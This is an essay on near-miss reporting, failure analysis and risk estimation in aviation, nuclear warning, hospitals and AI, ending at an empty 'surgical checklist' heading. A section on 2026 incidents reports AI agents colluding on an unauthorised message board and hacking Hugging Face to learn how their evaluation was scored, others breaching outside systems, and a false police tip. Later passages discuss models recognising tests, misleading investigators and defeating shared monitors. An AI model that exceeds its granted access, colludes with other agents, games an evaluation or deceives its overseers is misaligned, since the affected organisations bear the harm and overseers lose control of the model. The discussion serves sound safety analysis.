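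On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after the pilots misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The US government responded by creating a national system for reporting near misses in aviation.

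Some statistical evidence also suggests that near misses and accidents have similar causes. *Accident versus near miss causation* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2004) compared near misses on British railways with accidents that caused damage or injury. Only 3 of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency between levels of severity.

Other evidence goes against the triangle. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had taken its improving record on personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. Fewer people were slipping on stairs or cutting their hands, but those accidents have little to do with why a refinery explodes. National figures also separate the two. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, recorded injuries and illnesses in private workplaces fell from 3.6 to 2.8 per 100 full-time workers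 between 2009 and 2019, while deaths stood at 3.5 per 100,000 in both years. (Some of the fall in injuries may be a fall in reporting.)

A small event seems to be useful for understanding a disaster when it followed part of the same path. The United crew did what the TWA crew did but missed the mountain, while a cut hand at a refinery is not a step towards an explosion. Investigators need to know the path to tell the difference, and in aviation they learn it from earlier crashes. Nobody has seen the whole path to an existential catastrophe, so the claim that an incident lies on it depends on a theory of how the catastrophe would happen.

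A near miss can also be read in two ways, because either a safeguard or good luck may have stopped the failure from getting worse. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, hot gas had damaged booster rocket seals on several shuttle flights. Managers took the safe landings as evidence that the shuttle could tolerate the damage.

### Nuclear false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced false reports of incoming missiles twice in four days.

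The Soviet Union and Russia had alarms too. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm before radar could confirm that it was, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked as if it might be a submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached them.

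These cases are very good evidence about mechanisms. They show that test data, a cheap component, an unusual angle of the sun or a lost message can each make it look as if an attack is under way. Engineers can act on that without knowing the probability of war, and after 1979 the US military built a separate facility to keep tests off the live system. As with the TWA crash, the path to disaster is reasonably clear. A leader believes a false warning and orders a launch before anyone finds the error.

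They do not give a probability of war, though. The annual risk of war by false alarm is the number of alarms per year multiplied by the chance that an alarm leads to a launch. A US Senate report counted about 3,700 low-level alarms in the 18 months to June 1980. None led to war, so the rule of three gives an upper limit per alarm of:

3/3,700 ≈ 0.08%

Multiplying that figure by the roughly 2,470 alarms per year gives an upper limit of two nuclear wars a year. The limit would be the same with ten alarms or ten million in the same period, because the number of alarms cancels out, leaving 3 divided by 1.5 years. Counting alarms therefore adds no information beyond the fact that 18 months passed without a nuclear war.

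Counting only the serious alarms doesn't help much. If each of the four episodes above had a 1 in 10 chance of starting a war, there was a 66% chance of getting through all of them. If the chance was 1 in 10,000, survival was almost certain. Survival was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely at the lower risk, though the two risks differ by a factor of a thousand. The list of four is also incomplete, since governments keep such episodes secret and Petrov's story became public only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The circumstances varied too, and an alarm that officers dismissed in a quiet week might have ended differently during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

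### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI published a report and let METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored.

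Other cases soon came to light. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurer, and that OpenAI waited a month before notifying the government through an email to a general inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after a newspaper asked.

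In October Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by its own models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model used the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July, and Anthropic did not notice until late September. Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

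The incidents are valuable evidence about mechanisms. Several began, much like the 1979 alarm, with a test that was not properly separated from the outside world, and Anthropic's remedy resembles the one the American military chose. The incidents also show agents going beyond their instructions to finish a task, and in the Hugging Face case the agents did so together.

It is harder to say whether they are near misses for an existential catastrophe. People who fear losing control of AI expect it to begin with systems that evade restrictions and acquire access nobody gave them. That has now happened, but the later steps have not. Agents trying to find out how a test is scored are still some way from agents that seize lasting power and keep people from taking it back. How close the Hugging Face agents came to catastrophe depends on which theory of how it would unfold is right.

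The reported incidents do not give a failure rate. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after the Hugging Face attack, AI companies quickly found similar cases that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. The apparent surge is therefore partly a result of companies looking for such cases. The figure of 700 agents out of 1,200 is closer to one failure than to 700 independent ones, because the agents were in contact with each other, so it is not a failure rate of 58%.

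AI investigators also face the risk that the technology they are examining will deceive them. In a hospital investigation, a nurse may be reluctant to talk, but a drug or an infusion pump cannot deceive anyone. Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward AI models for misleading testers and investigators, and some models already show signs of recognizing when people are testing them.

### What the reporting rules leave out

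The policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, uses the Hugging Face attack to test existing reporting rules. Californian officials said the attack fell below the state's legal threshold for reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents through voluntary disclosures, government evaluators and outside research, not through reporting laws.

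| Rules | Deadline | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Critical safety incidents", narrowly defined |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same definition |
| European Union | Without undue delay | "Serious incidents" |
| US federal guidance | Voluntary | Loss of control by the operator, and near misses |

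Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the American state laws. It is also uncertain whether OpenAI had to report the attack in Europe. The EU's definition covers deaths and injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property. Guidance from the European Commission adds cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding. The EU's AI Office nevertheless found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened its own investigation.

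The newest US federal reporting process dates from October 2026. After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's AI task force said that developers must report incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the reporting system. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary guidance. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's safeguards, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It also defines a near miss and sets up channels for reporting both. At the end of November, according to Fischer and Presta, still no federal law clearly required companies to report a breakout.

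The federal definition is better for learning because it depends on what went wrong, not on how much harm resulted. Hospitals missed so much harm largely because they defined it narrowly, and a threshold based on deaths or damage would exclude almost every event that could give warning of something worse. GovAI recommends including near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use.

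The experience of hospitals suggests that more reports will not be enough. GovAI also wants independent investigations of the most serious events, rules on what data companies must preserve, and checks that companies fix the problems they find. These proposals address almost every complaint made by Macrae and by Peerally and colleagues. An outside inquiry can still be too narrow. GovAI says the voluntary investigations, such as the one into the Hugging Face attack, produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited.

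A candid incident report can be used against the company that wrote it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and health care. A reporting system can aim to help people learn or to hold them responsible, but few do both, because people who expect a fine keep quiet. In American aviation, NASA collects voluntary reports and can promise anonymity, a separate board investigates accidents, and a third agency regulates the airlines. Wei and Heim regard NASA's system as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. AI has no such division of roles yet, and in November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported. GovAI suggests testing a "safe harbour", which would give some legal protection to companies that report early.

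Reports from developers would also miss incidents involving models that anyone can download, since developers cannot see what people do with them. Matias and Zhang therefore propose collecting reports from everyone who supplies or deploys AI systems. American authorities similarly collect reports about pesticides from doctors, farm workers and poison centres.

### Recording ordinary use

Incident reports cover only what went wrong, so they lack the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate. Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes recording every exchange between a professional and an AI system, including the ones that go well. The proposal is inspired by John Snow, who traced cholera to contaminated water before anyone understood the bacterium. Similarly, an institution might learn which uses of AI tend to go wrong without understanding how the model works internally.

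Each record would have eight fields:

- the task, the AI's recommendation and its reasons
- how much harm a wrong answer could do
- one score for whether the recommendation follows the relevant policy, and another for whether evidence supports the reasons
- whether the professional overrode the AI, and what they did instead

A second AI model would do the scoring. In a small demonstration, it scored treatment plans that two older AI models and a board of specialists had written for 19 fictional patients with rheumatic disease. When it scored the 57 plans again, it gave the same policy score 84% of the time and the same evidence score 81% of the time.

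That shows consistency but doesn't establish accuracy. The specialists' plans scored no higher for evidence than GPT-3.5's, partly because the specialists wrote tersely and drew on research outside the guideline the scoring model used. Nobody has yet shown that a low score predicts harm to patients. Tempest-Walters calls the proposal analogous to epidemiology rather than a form of it, because the measuring instrument is the same kind of system as what it measures.

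If it works, the method would measure the share of AI recommendations of a given type that conflict with policy or evidence, which incident reports cannot do. But it needs a written policy, a body of evidence and a responsible human reviewer. An agent that leaves its assigned task operates without any of these, so the records would probably not have included the Hugging Face attack. A low rate of bad medical advice would also be as poor an indicator of the risk of losing control of AI as BP's injury rate was of the risk of explosions.

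### Learning by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that societies become safe mainly by making mistakes and correcting them. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he criticized what he called "trial without error", the policy of allowing nothing new until its supporters have shown that it will do no harm. He argued that this would stop almost everything new, since nobody can know in advance that something is harmless, and that existing dangers would go on killing people whom a new technology might have saved. In an earlier book, *Risk and Culture*, Wildavsky and the anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to another, where people may be less used to coping with it.

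Experience in medicine supports much of this. Surgeons could not have made new operations safe without performing them, and if they had waited for proof of safety, patients would have died of untreated illness.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives the standard reply that trial and error cannot be the approach to a catastrophe that nobody could learn from and then put right. This is correct about the final error, but people may still be able to learn from smaller ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not capable of ending civilisation, and people could stop them, study what they had done and change how companies run tests. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, and if its early failures resemble the later ones, Wildavsky's method could remove many hazards while they are still survivable. It would fail if a system behaved well until it was capable enough to resist correction,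 because people might then be unable to recover from its first serious error.

Learning from incidents could also fail because it is too slow. American hospitals have 45 days to complete a root cause analysis, and the wrong-lens case shows that even then they may fix the wrong thing. Cataract surgery hardly changes in that time, but AI companies may replace a model before anyone has finished investigating it. Anthropic took about two months just to notice a false tip to the police.

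## Analysing failures before they happen

Investigators can begin only after something has gone wrong. Engineers who design aircraft and nuclear power stations also try to work out beforehand how a system could fail, and in 2001 the main accreditor of American hospitals began requiring every hospital to do at least one such analysis a year. These methods don't need a past accident, but most of them need an estimate of how likely each part of a system is to fail, and that estimate usually comes from experience. For existential risks, their advantage over methods that count events may therefore be smaller than it looks.

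### Scoring the ways a drug infusion can fail

Hospitals mostly use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team procedure that lists the ways a process can fail and scores each one. In 2001 a team at an American children's hospital applied it to drug infusions, in which a pump delivers a drug slowly into a patient's vein. The analysis went as follows:

1. The team divided the process into six steps: choosing the drug, the dose and the flow rate, calculating and ordering the infusion, preparing the solution, and programming the pump.
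2. For each step they listed what could go wrong, such as a calculation error that makes the solution ten times too strong.
3. They scored each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A 10 meant, respectively, that the failure would kill the patient, that it was almost certain to happen, and that staff had virtually no chance of noticing it in time.
4. They multiplied the three scores to get a "risk priority number", which can be at most 1,000.
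5. They redesigned the steps with the highest numbers.

Suppose a nurse could mix a solution at the wrong strength, and the team scores this 9 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 6 for detection. The risk priority number is 9 × 5 × 6 = 270.

In the hospital's original process, the last three steps all scored above 225. The hospital introduced standard strengths for each drug, moved much of the mixing from the bedside to the pharmacy, and let most bags hang for 72 hours instead of 24 so that staff prepared fewer of them. Afterwards no step scored above 100, and nurses prepared over 1,500 fewer infusions a year. The lower scores were the opinion of the people who had designed the new process. The changes were probably real improvements, but the team never measured how many errors reached patients, since that would have taken years.

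Two teams may also score the same process differently. In 2009, teams at two hospitals in one English health service trust separately analysed how staff used the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They agreed on the main steps, but of the 50 possible failures each team listed, only 17 appeared on both lists. Their scores also differed so much that they would have spent money on different problems.

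*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the two teams' results with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. The teams also expected most failures to happen at least once a month, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents expected them about once a year. Because many incidents go unreported, the teams' frequency estimates may have been closer to the truth, but underreporting doesn't explain why they overlooked omitted doses.

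People who handled these drugs at work missed a common way for the process to fail. A list of the ways civilisation could end will presumably have gaps too, and there is no database of past extinctions to check it against. Mapping the process, which requires no scores, was the part of FMEA that held up best.

### Why the scores cannot rank an extinction risk

Suppose a team scores a hazard that would cause human extinction but is very unlikely and gives no warning. It then scores a moderate problem that keeps coming back:

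Extinction hazard: 10 × 1 × 10 = 100

Moderate recurrent problem: 5 × 5 × 5 = 125

The team would deal with the moderate problem first. The highest severity score is 10, which the children's hospital gave to the death of one patient, so killing eight billion people cannot score any higher. The lowest occurrence score is 1, which the hospital used for failures that people could imagine but nobody had reported. A large asteroid impact and a collider accident that destroyed the Earth would both get a 1, although the earlier estimates imply that the impact is at least 80,000 times as likely in any year.

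A longer scale would not solve the problem, because the scores are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl and colleagues describe two failures that both score 192, one with a severity of 3 (3 × 8 × 8) and the other with a severity of 8 (8 × 3 × 8). One more point of severity adds 64 to the first total and 24 to the second, though nobody decided that the extra point should matter more in the first case. To compare an extinction hazard with anything else, an analyst needs actual probabilities and numbers of deaths.

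### Fault trees

FMEA also considers failures one at a time. A doctor's mistake in an order and a pharmacist's habit of skipping a check may each be harmless alone but together result in a patient getting the wrong drug. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) deals with such combinations by computing the probability of an accident from the probabilities of the failures that lead to it. Engineers developed it for nuclear power and spaceflight.

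The analyst starts with the accident and works backwards, drawing a diagram called a fault tree. Suppose the accident is that an infusion pump stops and nobody notices. This requires the pump to stop *and* the alarm to fail. The pump stops if the power fails *or* the motor fails *or* something blocks the tube. For "and", the analyst multiplies the probabilities. For "or", the analyst adds them and subtracts the small overlap. If each basic failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000:

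Pump stops: 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.001 ≈ 0.003

Pump stops and alarm fails: 0.003 × 0.001 = 3 in a million

Sociotechnical PRA, the version for hospitals, includes human behaviour. A patient can also miss a drug because of something a nurse does or something about the patient. If the tree includes three such events, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each sufficient by itself, the chance that the patient doesn't get the drug rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 1,000, and making the pump more reliable would barely reduce it.

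Factories have long kept records of equipment failures. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by the AI safety institute MIRI, describes reliability engineering, which includes PRA, as a core part of manufacturing since just after the Second World War. Hospitals seldom have measured rates for human errors, so analysts ask the staff to estimate them. For example, analysts ask nurses whether they skip checking the patient's wristband for 1, 5 or 50 of every 100 doses. The answers are rough, but the hospital can correct the tree as incidents occur.

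Nobody could correct a fault tree for nuclear war in this way, because no leader has ever believed a false alarm and ordered a launch.

### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying probabilities in this way assumes that the failures are independent. If the pump and its alarm share a power supply, a power cut stops the pump and silences the alarm. The probability of an unnoticed stop is then about 1 in 1,000, more than 300 times the figure above. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one event that defeats several safeguards at once.

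The best-known picture of layered safeguards in medicine is the Swiss cheese model, from the psychologist James Reason. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. If a doctor orders ten times the right dose, a pharmacist, a nurse or the pump's dose limit could each stop it. Some holes are mistakes by the people on duty. Others come from earlier decisions about design, staffing or budgets, which can open holes in several slices at once. For example, a ward with too few staff has both tired doctors and hurried nurses.

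Suppose a hazard has to get past four safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If they are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 times:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that disables all four. That cause occurs 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time, so all four fail together about once in 100 times. This is 100 times the risk if they failed independently, even though each safeguard still works nine times out of ten. Adding a fifth safeguard with the same weakness would leave the risk at about 1 in 100, but halving the frequency of the shared cause would halve the risk.

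Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence for humanity as a whole. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience ensures that some people survive and recover. Their examples show how different hazards could get through each layer:

| Hazard | Gets past prevention | Gets past response | Gets past resilience |
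|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Terrorists release it deliberately | It spreads from person to person | People carry it everywhere they live |
| Asteroid | Nobody causes it | Its effects are global from the start | Dust keeps crops from growing |
| Nuclear war after a false alarm | A system malfunctions | A few people can launch a vast arsenal | Smoke cools the climate and ruins harvests |
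| Advanced AI | Developers do not foresee how fast it will learn | One improvement makes it far more powerful | It kills people to stop them interfering |

The probability of extinction from a hazard is:

p = c × g × e

The risk of extinction is the product of the chances that a hazard causes a catastrophe (*c*), that the catastrophe becomes global (*g*), and that a global catastrophe kills everyone (*e*). If these are 10%, 10% and 1%, the risk is 1 in 10,000. Reducing *e* from 1% to 0.5% halves that risk, as does reducing *c* from 10% to 5%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which of the three chances is easiest to halve. After a large asteroid strikes, *g* is close to 100% and hard to change, so money would do more good if spent on deflecting asteroids or storing food. If a budget is large enough, they expect the best plan to reduce all three chances, because the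 cheapest ways to reduce any one of them soon run out.

The formula is correct even when the layers are not independent, provided that *g* and *e* are the chances after the earlier layers have failed. But it is easy to make the mistake of estimating them from ordinary times. Hospitals may be good at containing outbreaks in peacetime and bad at it after a nuclear war. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call conditions that weaken several layers "risk factors", and give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes to this one that crews could not use the usual separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Because the analysis leaves out interactions between the layers, it is more useful for finding where defences are needed than for estimating the size of the risk.

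AI companies' safeguards could easily share a weakness. A company might test a model before release, have a second model monitor it, read its explanations of its own actions and investigate anything suspicious. A model that could recognise tests and mislead people might get past most of these four safeguards, and a monitoring model from the same training process might have the same faults as the model it monitors.

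### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A calculated risk also depends on the calculation being right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

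P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose the argument looks solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and suppose that if it is flawed the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Then:

P(X) ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1 in a million

The answer is 1,000 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

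A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. By one estimate, between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues also cite hospital evidence that staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, despite knowing a patient's life may depend on it. Risk analysts have more time to check their calculations, but are unlikely to be thousands of times more accurate.

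The mistake can be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20–40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 understood the physics but left a reaction involving lithium out of their model. The explosion was equivalent to 15 million tonnes of TNT instead of the predicted 4–8 million, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another metric.

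Ord and colleagues also examined the safety case for the collider at Brookhaven. Physicists had put the chance below 2 in a billion per year that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

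Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom argued that its safety case neglected survivorship bias, and Ord and colleagues thought this was a real flaw. If Thomas is right that survivorship bias needs no correction, the criticism was mistaken. Either way, physicists or philosophers had published a faulty argument about the destruction of the Earth, and it took years for anyone to notice.

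The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance that such a number is wrong is far greater than the number itself. Mangano and a colleague gave a better defence in their published analysis, which combined several arguments, so that an error in one need not affect another. One argument is that established theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Another is that, even if those theories are wrong, black holes dangerous enough to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

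Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. They replied that nobody knows of any way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world. They also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there was a 90% chance that their argument was wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the overall estimate would still be about one in ten million, 100 times the report's figure.

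The argument shows that tiny calculated probabilities are untrustworthy, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. The one in a million figure depends on two assumptions, and the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is flawed is especially hard to estimate. If that chance were also one in a billion, the report's figure would hardly change. The argument also makes little difference to risks that are already large. A few more chances in a million would matter to a company that claimed its model had a one in a billion chance of causing extinction, but not to someone who already thinks advanced AI has a 10% chance of doing so.

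### Putting numbers on AI

Some aviation standards require the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can attempt that calculation because they know how an aircraft's parts fit together and how often each part fails. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same approach does not work for AI because nobody can divide a modern AI model into components with known failure rates. The paper compares such a model to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. The model may also cause a disaster in a way that is missing from the fault tree.

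Wisakanto and colleagues propose a different procedure. Assessors go through a list of the system's capabilities, its areas of knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they consider what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. They then trace the steps from the system to the harm. For example, a model that reasons well might exploit a security flaw, disrupt a power grid and leave people without electricity. Assessors also work backwards from possible harms, as in a fault tree.

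Finally, assessors assign each scenario a likelihood and a severity and record their reasons. They choose from broad bands, such as one for each power of ten, because the evidence cannot support exact probabilities. Some of the evidence comes from tests of the model and from comparable systems already in use. For the steps that depend on how society reacts, they rely mostly on expert judgement, informed by historical parallels. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

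Broad probability bands avoid false precision, but the uncertainty grows with every step. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and the assessors think each has between a 1% and a 10% chance of following from the one before. The probability of the whole sequence is then between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. Even this range could be too low if the assessors failed to notice that one cause could produce several of the steps.

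*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that poor data are no reason to give up on such estimates. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to extract rough probabilities from expert opinion. When doing nothing also has consequences, they have to use the evidence available. This is a good argument for making an estimate, but the shuttle engineers had examined damaged seals from earlier flights, whereas AI assessors have no evidence as close to the catastrophe they fear.

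An analyst can also map the steps without assigning probabilities. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws flowcharts for six dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, and sudden and gradual loss of control. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass death. The intermediate steps show where people could intervene. Chin does not say how likely any path is. This is sensible, because people easily find a detailed story convincing even though every extra step makes it less probable.

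### Safety is not the same as reliability

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has a more basic objection to methods that add up failures. She argues in *Safety-III* that people in health care often confuse safety with reliability. A gun that always fires is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping centre, but it is safe only in the desert. Likewise, a hospital can very reliably carry out a procedure that harms patients. According to Leveson, most major accidents happen while the system is operating very reliably.

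Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish harm that AI systems cause through incompetence from harm they cause by being good at something people do not want. They expect competent systems to cause the greater harm. FMEA and fault trees are designed to find parts that break, so they could easily miss a system that works as built but pursues the wrong goal.

Leveson's alternative begins with the losses people want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system, such as a patient being about to receive the wrong drug. The analyst then asks who or what is supposed to keep the system out of that state, and why their control might be inadequate. The answer may involve managers, regulators, software or budgets as much as the nurse giving the drug. Leveson rejects the idea that an accident has a single root cause, and puts little emphasis on probabilities.

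This transfers to existential risk better than scoring does. An AI company can treat "an agent under test has access to the live internet" as a hazard without knowing how often it would lead to disaster. It can then check who controls that access and what would happen if they made a mistake, which would have been useful before the incidents of 2026.

The approach has two limitations. A government can't use it alone to decide whether to spend its next billion on AI, pandemics or nuclear weapons, because that choice depends partly on how likely each catastrophe is. Its results would also be hard to check. Leveson credits systems methods with large reductions in aviation accidents, but airlines make millions of flights a year and can see whether a change has worked. Nobody could check a control system for preventing extinction in the same way.

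### Does high-reliability engineering have lessons for AGI?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that people worried about existential risk had made one of "the dumbest mistakes" by rejecting safety practices from other kinds of engineering. Achiam later called for detailed written specifications of how AI systems should behave. A safety researcher replied in February 2026 with *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a post on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The researcher used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues had built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere.

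These engineers know exactly what a device has to do and what conditions it will face. They can predict its performance from that of its parts, and they compare those predictions with measurements from many tests. A surprising result is useful even if the device passes, because it shows they have misunderstood something.

The post's answer to the question in its title is both no and yes. It is no because nobody can write a specification for the most valuable uses of AGI. Engineers can specify that a bridge must not fall down or sway too much, but an AI system that founded a company and ran it as well as Jeff Bezos ran Amazon would do things nobody had thought of in advance. In 1994 not even Bezos could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because no such business existed.

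A specification might instead list what the system must not do, such as break the law. The author replies that if a capable system followed any such list to the letter, it would find loopholes. If it followed the spirit of the rules, a long list would be unnecessary, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a system would follow the spirit.

The author compares AGI to a solar probe whose sensor had to work the first time it entered the Sun's atmosphere. AGI likewise has to work the first time it could permanently take power from people, and the author thinks only deep understanding and careful testing give it a chance of doing so. A specification for AGI would presumably describe the system's motives instead of its actions. The author does not know how to write one and thinks no AI company is close to doing so.

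Readers replied that companies already write long specifications for chatbots, and that these seem to work fairly well. One suggested starting with narrow tasks and making a model succeed 99.99% of the time. The author answered that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still crash at high speed in cold rain. Similarly, AI models can be very reliable in familiar situations and still fail in unfamiliar ones.

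Gradual progress would not necessarily help either. The author compares it to testing whether a nuclear bomb could set fire to the atmosphere by starting with a bomb a tenth of the size. Even if the small bomb did no damage, the large one might. As with Wildavsky's trial and error, whether gradual progress helps depends on whether early AI systems fail in the same ways as later ones, and the bomb comparison holds only if they do not.

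The most hopeful reply came from a reader with experience of building reliable computer networks, who argued that if 99.9% of AI systems behaved well, the good ones could watch the bad ones, much as engineers build dependable networks from undependable machines. This would work if the failures were independent. But copies of one model share the same training and flaws, so whatever made one turn against its operators could affect the others at the same time.

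## Trials of safety measures and the use of substitute outcomes

A hospital team can analyse a process and choose a safeguard without knowing whether it works. Medicine's most reliable way to find out is a randomised trial, in which researchers decide by chance who gets the safeguard and then count the injuries in both groups. Some of the best-known safety programmes did not begin with one, and the arguments about them show how hard it is to measure a safeguard's effect even when the harm is common.

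### Central lines in Michigan

In 2004 intensive care units across Michigan started a programme to prevent central-line infections. Before inserting a line, doctors were to wash their hands, cover themselves and the patient with sterile barriers, and clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine. They were also to avoid the vein in the groin if possible and remove lines that patients no longer needed. Each unit had a cart with the supplies and a checklist, and staff stopped any colleague who skipped a step, except in an emergency.

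Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, analysed 375,757 line days from 103 units. The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 line days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. A model that adjusted for hospital size and type put the fall at 66%. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, but this overstates the improvement, because a typical unit had about 500 line days in that time and, even at a rate of 1.4, had roughly an even chance of seeing no infections.

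The study compared each unit with itself at an earlier date. Pronovost and colleagues said randomising was not feasible because every unit wanted the programme and wanted to choose when to start. No group of units went without the programme, so the study could not show how far infections would have fallen anyway. Of the 103 units, 48 supplied no baseline figures, mostly because they began the programme immediately. But among the 53 that reported throughout, infections fell even further, by 85%.

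Later studies had comparison groups. *Explaining Matching Michigan* cites a trial elsewhere that randomised whole hospitals and found that those using the programme improved faster than the general trend. Another study compared 95 of the Michigan hospitals with 364 in the surrounding region. Deaths in hospital fell more in Michigan, but the change in deaths within 30 days was not significantly different. England copied the programme between 2009 and 2011, and infections fell by 60%, although *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* notes that hospitals varied a lot in how they detected and reported them. The programme probably prevented infections, but it is less clear how many lives it saved.

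### The surgical checklist

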